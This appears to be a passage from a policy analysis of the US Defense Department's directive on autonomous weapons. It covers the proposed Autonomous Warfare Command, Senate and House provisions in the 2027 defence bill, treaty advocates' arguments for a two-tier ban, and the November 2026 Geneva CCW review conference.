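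A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons with nobody in the loop. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise any offensive weapon of this kind, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so. More than a decade after the policy was introduced, the department's spokespeople still add to the confusion that Kahn hoped the revision would clear up.

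The 90 days ended in early September. By early December no new version had appeared publicly, so the January 2023 text was apparently still in force. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive, but the notice doesn't have to be public.

In the meantime, Hegseth has begun to reorganise the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's organisers plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Formally creating the command requires legislation, but the organisers write that Hegseth can delegate his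 existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The current directive would apply to the new command without amendment, because it covers all combatant commands. The commander could not use a weapon outside the terms of that weapon's approval or exemption. However, Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and plans for it to work with industry to build uncrewed weapons quickly. The directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. If the new command starts developing its own weapons, the Pentagon should add it to that list. Otherwise the weapons would still need approval, but it would be less clear who had to request it.

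### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. It has already increased its oversight of autonomous weapons through the defence act for 2026, which, Lawfare notes, gives it more insight into the department's legal analysis. The bill for 2027 could go much further.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's shorter version would have the Pentagon update its policy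 on many of the same subjects, and would leave it more discretion.

These are presumably among the provisions that Kahn and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, called "specific, micro-level regulation".

The supervision requirement shows how detailed rules could cause trouble. Under the directive, senior officials can approve a weapon that operates without supervision if it meets the other conditions. A strict reading of the Senate's language might rule out a drone that loses its radio link to jamming, even if it searches only a small area for a single type of target. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it could correct a bad rule sooner than the ten-year cycle would have.

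A law also has the advantage that the Pentagon can't rewrite it by itself, as it can a directive. Kahn values the directive partly because it binds officials, and putting its review process into law would bind them more firmly. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by protecting the human role in decisions to use force, so he doesn't object to legislation as such. His objection to the Senate draft, and probably Kahn's, is about how much detail belongs in a law.

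Supporters of stricter rules think the directive leaves too much to the Pentagon. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. If that means service members must approve each attack, the proposal goes well beyond the directive. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (22 October), the Center for American Progress called for "robust guardrails" in the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

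Others doubt that putting the directive into law would be enough. The analyst Tsotniashvili told Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) that the bill was a step forward, but that without ways to hold people accountable it might preserve only "the appearance of human control". The Senate's plan for checking the weapons also has a practical weakness because, according to Liang, it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

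The watchdog POGO describes the bill as "almost done". According to Just Security, it was increasingly likely to include substantive rules on military AI. It is still unclear whether the final version will follow the Senate's detailed rules or the House's more deferential approach.

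## What advocates of a treaty answer

No treaty advocate appears to have answered Kahn by name, so the criticism that follows is of a position she shares with others. The closest thing to a direct debate ran in the magazine CQ Researcher in November 2022, and she took no part in it. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Human Rights Watch argued for banning lethal autonomous weapons, while Alexandra Seymour of CNAS argued that an outright ban would put the United States and like-minded countries at a strategic disadvantage (Seymour 2022).

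### Why they want a treaty

Human Rights Watch's main objection to autonomous weapons is moral. It argues that machines cannot appreciate the value of a human life, and that a weapon that chooses its own victims treats people as data points to sort and perhaps attack. Making the weapons more accurate would not answer this objection. Someone could accept everything Kahn says about definitions and still think it wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person. The objection is much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles.

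Advocates also worry that nobody would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the example of the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its Russian operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators had selected a type of target rather than a victim.

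The example doesn't fit the argument well. The drone apparently killed those people because it flew badly, not because it misidentified them as a target, and an ordinary missile that hit the same building would raise much the same question. Some lawyers hold that commanders remain responsible for whatever they launch and for taking proper precautions. The gap in responsibility would be clearer if a drone misidentified a family's car as an army truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that if jamming has cut the link, investigators may be unable to establish what the drone detected.

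Their third argument is that the directive binds only one department of one government, which can waive the senior review and rewrite the policy. It does not protect a civilian in Ukraine from a Russian drone. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic list nine countries besides the United States that are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, including China, Israel, Russia and Turkey.

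### What Human Rights Watch and Harvard found wanting

Human Rights Watch and the clinic published their review of the revised directive on 14 February 2023, five weeks before Kahn's Lawfare article, so it is not a reply to her. They agree with her that the revision changed little. But she thought the policy mainly needed explaining, while they thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to fix it.

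The advocates' most basic complaint is that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without making clear what level is appropriate or who decides. They also note that the 2012 procedures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons were robust, whereas the new ones only have to provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times. They raised some of the other changes with a Pentagon official at a briefing.

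| Change in 2023 | The reviewers' concern | The official's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An "unintended engagement" now means force used against an unintended target, not force that damages one | Testers may overlook harm to civilians from a strike on the intended target | The new wording broadens the term |
| The text no longer mentions losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties | "Control" covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm | People had asked how "control" differs from "judgment" |
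| "Shall" became "will" | "Shall" signals a legal obligation | The change follows the department's style guide |

These changes probably matter less than the reviewers feared. Senior officials must still check that a weapon's design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and the glossary still lists enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. The complaint about exports is more serious, because the directive allows foreign sales under the existing rules, and a buyer might use a weapon in ways American officials never approved.

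The reviewers credit the revision with some improvements, such as requiring a weapon to finish its attack within a set area as well as a set time. But they warn that more specific procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense also thought the revision had made a vague review workable without imposing major new limits. Kahn praised this clarity, but whether it is a virtue depends largely on whether one wants such weapons to pass the review.

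According to the review, the directive's main omission is a prohibition, since it does not rule out any weapon in advance. Human Rights Watch and the clinic want states to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest.

### Is a blanket ban what they propose?

The campaign originally sought to ban weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Its 2013 founding statement, quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called on governments to "preemptively ban" them. Human Rights Watch (2018) later told the Geneva talks that requiring meaningful human control was the same thing as prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons.

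The leading organisations now ask for a two-tier treaty. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or target humans directly. It would restrict the others by limiting their targets and the area, duration and scale of their use.

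By March 2023, when Kahn wrote in her main article that most discussions had focused on outright bans, the International Human Rights Clinic had already reported that most treaty supporters wanted both prohibitions and regulations. Her objection does apply to some proposals, since some countries want a blanket ban and in 2024 Pope Francis urged the G7 leaders to ban such weapons. But it does not address the combination of prohibitions and regulations that has the most support.

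Applying the two designs to actual weapons shows how they differ. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the ICRC's proposal, which does not go through these cases.

| Weapon | Blanket ban | Two-tier treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Prohibited | Allowed, with limits |
| Harpy searching an area for radars | Prohibited | Allowed, with limits |
| Swarm told to kill everyone in an area | Prohibited | Prohibited |
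| The Zaporizhzhia drone, sent to find fuel tanks | Prohibited | Prohibited only if it counts as unpredictable |

A two-tier treaty would let navies keep their missile defences, but it would also rely on terms that are hard to define. Predictability, like autonomy, is a matter of degree. A drone designed to attack tanks is aimed at objects, but those objects have people inside. Kahn's worry about loopholes also partly applies, because an army might use a software update to change a drone's permitted targets from vehicles to people.

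The regulations in the second tier look a good deal like the directive. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, the draft then under discussion in Geneva called for:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on target type, time, area, scale and number of attacks
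- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Kahn could accept most of this as good practice. She and the advocates of a treaty disagree mainly about whether any weapon should be banned outright and whether the rules should legally bind states. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) similarly criticizes "ban or bust" talk, which can hide how much states already agree on. Even the Geneva draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and Human Rights Watch was willing to leave that question to the negotiations.

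### Does the lack of a definition block a treaty?

The Geneva experts' characterisation of 4 September 2026, which Kahn and Horowitz distinguish from a definition, describes one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

The Pentagon's definition does not mention loss of life. A Phalanx firing at a missile would probably fall outside the Geneva wording, but a Patriot battery might not, since it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a ban, makes the same distinction in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he calls anti-missile systems "autonomous but not lethal".

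Aurel Sari, who analysed the text for EJIL: Talk!, sees a larger problem in the words "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. Under the looser phrase, a distant sensor or a program that analyses the sensor's data might count as part of a weapon, and states might have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. The phrase could also cover some of the decision-support systems that Kahn and Horowitz keep separate from weapons.

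Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, concedes in *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* that there is only "a fragile semblance of consensus" on basic definitions, but blames the lack of a treaty on missing political will. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations. That seems reasonable, because negotiators can settle a definition while they decide what the treaty will prohibit. They may need to do both together, since states will accept a broader definition if the weapons it covers are restricted rather than banned.

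### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had earlier proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

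Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Delegates continued informally to get around Russia's veto.

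Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, followed the drafting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

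At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, with a group of experts due to report in 2028. It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

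Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. Sceptics of a ban can cite the result as proof that major military powers will not accept one, and argue that diplomats should pursue smaller measures instead. Advocates can reply that nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. They can add that the consensus rule let a few countries block those rules, and that a binding protocol remains possible.

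In Løvold's account of the drafting, the delegates fought over whether to negotiate and whether the result would be binding, not over what counts as an autonomous weapon. This supports the advocates on one point, that a definition was not the immediate obstacle. It doesn't prove that a definition would have been easy to agree on, because a state that can prevent negotiations has no need to argue about definitions.

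### Can rules work without Russia and the United States?

In its August 2026 briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots urges willing states to go ahead with a treaty without the others. It counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. These states could negotiate outside the CCW or use the convention's Article 8, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

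By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That is one more than Article 8 requires, but supporting negotiations is easier than voting to bypass the United States and Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours in Geneva because they feared leaving with nothing.

The ICRC expects new rules to give weapons developers clarity and promote common standards, which might influence companies that sell to member states. But a treaty that only willing states join would not stop production in Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty to threats from Russia, which is good evidence for Kahn's doubt that a ban would hold.

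Some governments reject voluntary norms too. In 2024 more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the follow-up, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. If these governments won't accept even voluntary commitments, the failure of a treaty is weak evidence that norms would do better.

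Advocates had distrusted such commitments from the start. When Washington launched a political declaration in February 2023, Gizmodo quoted Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as saying it was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations". Horowitz, by contrast, warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations on binding rules might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Kahn's Autonomous Incidents Agreement avoids part of the difficulty because two rival militaries could agree to it without waiting for anyone else.

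### Do norms restrain anyone once the weapons are in use?

The ICRC bases its case for acting now on the early ban on blinding lasers. An early ban on autonomous weapons may still be possible. Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a large scale.

One weakness of the comparison is that autonomous weapons solve an urgent problem for armies facing heavy jamming. Russia has shown little interest in restraint, and one of its diplomats said in 2023 that human control was other delegations' priority and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Nothing reported from Ukraine suggests that voluntary norms have restrained either army. No treaty on these weapons exists, so nobody knows whether one would have worked better.

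A two-tier treaty might at least restrict an army at war less than a blanket ban would. Ukraine could probably keep drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, but would have to give up swarms that hunt people. A drone sent to search for vehicles under heavy jamming is a harder case. The September draft called for a way to deactivate a weapon, but a jammed drone cannot receive the order. Its operators would have to set limits before launch, such as a small search area and a timer that ends the mission. The directive already requires American weapons to operate within such limits.
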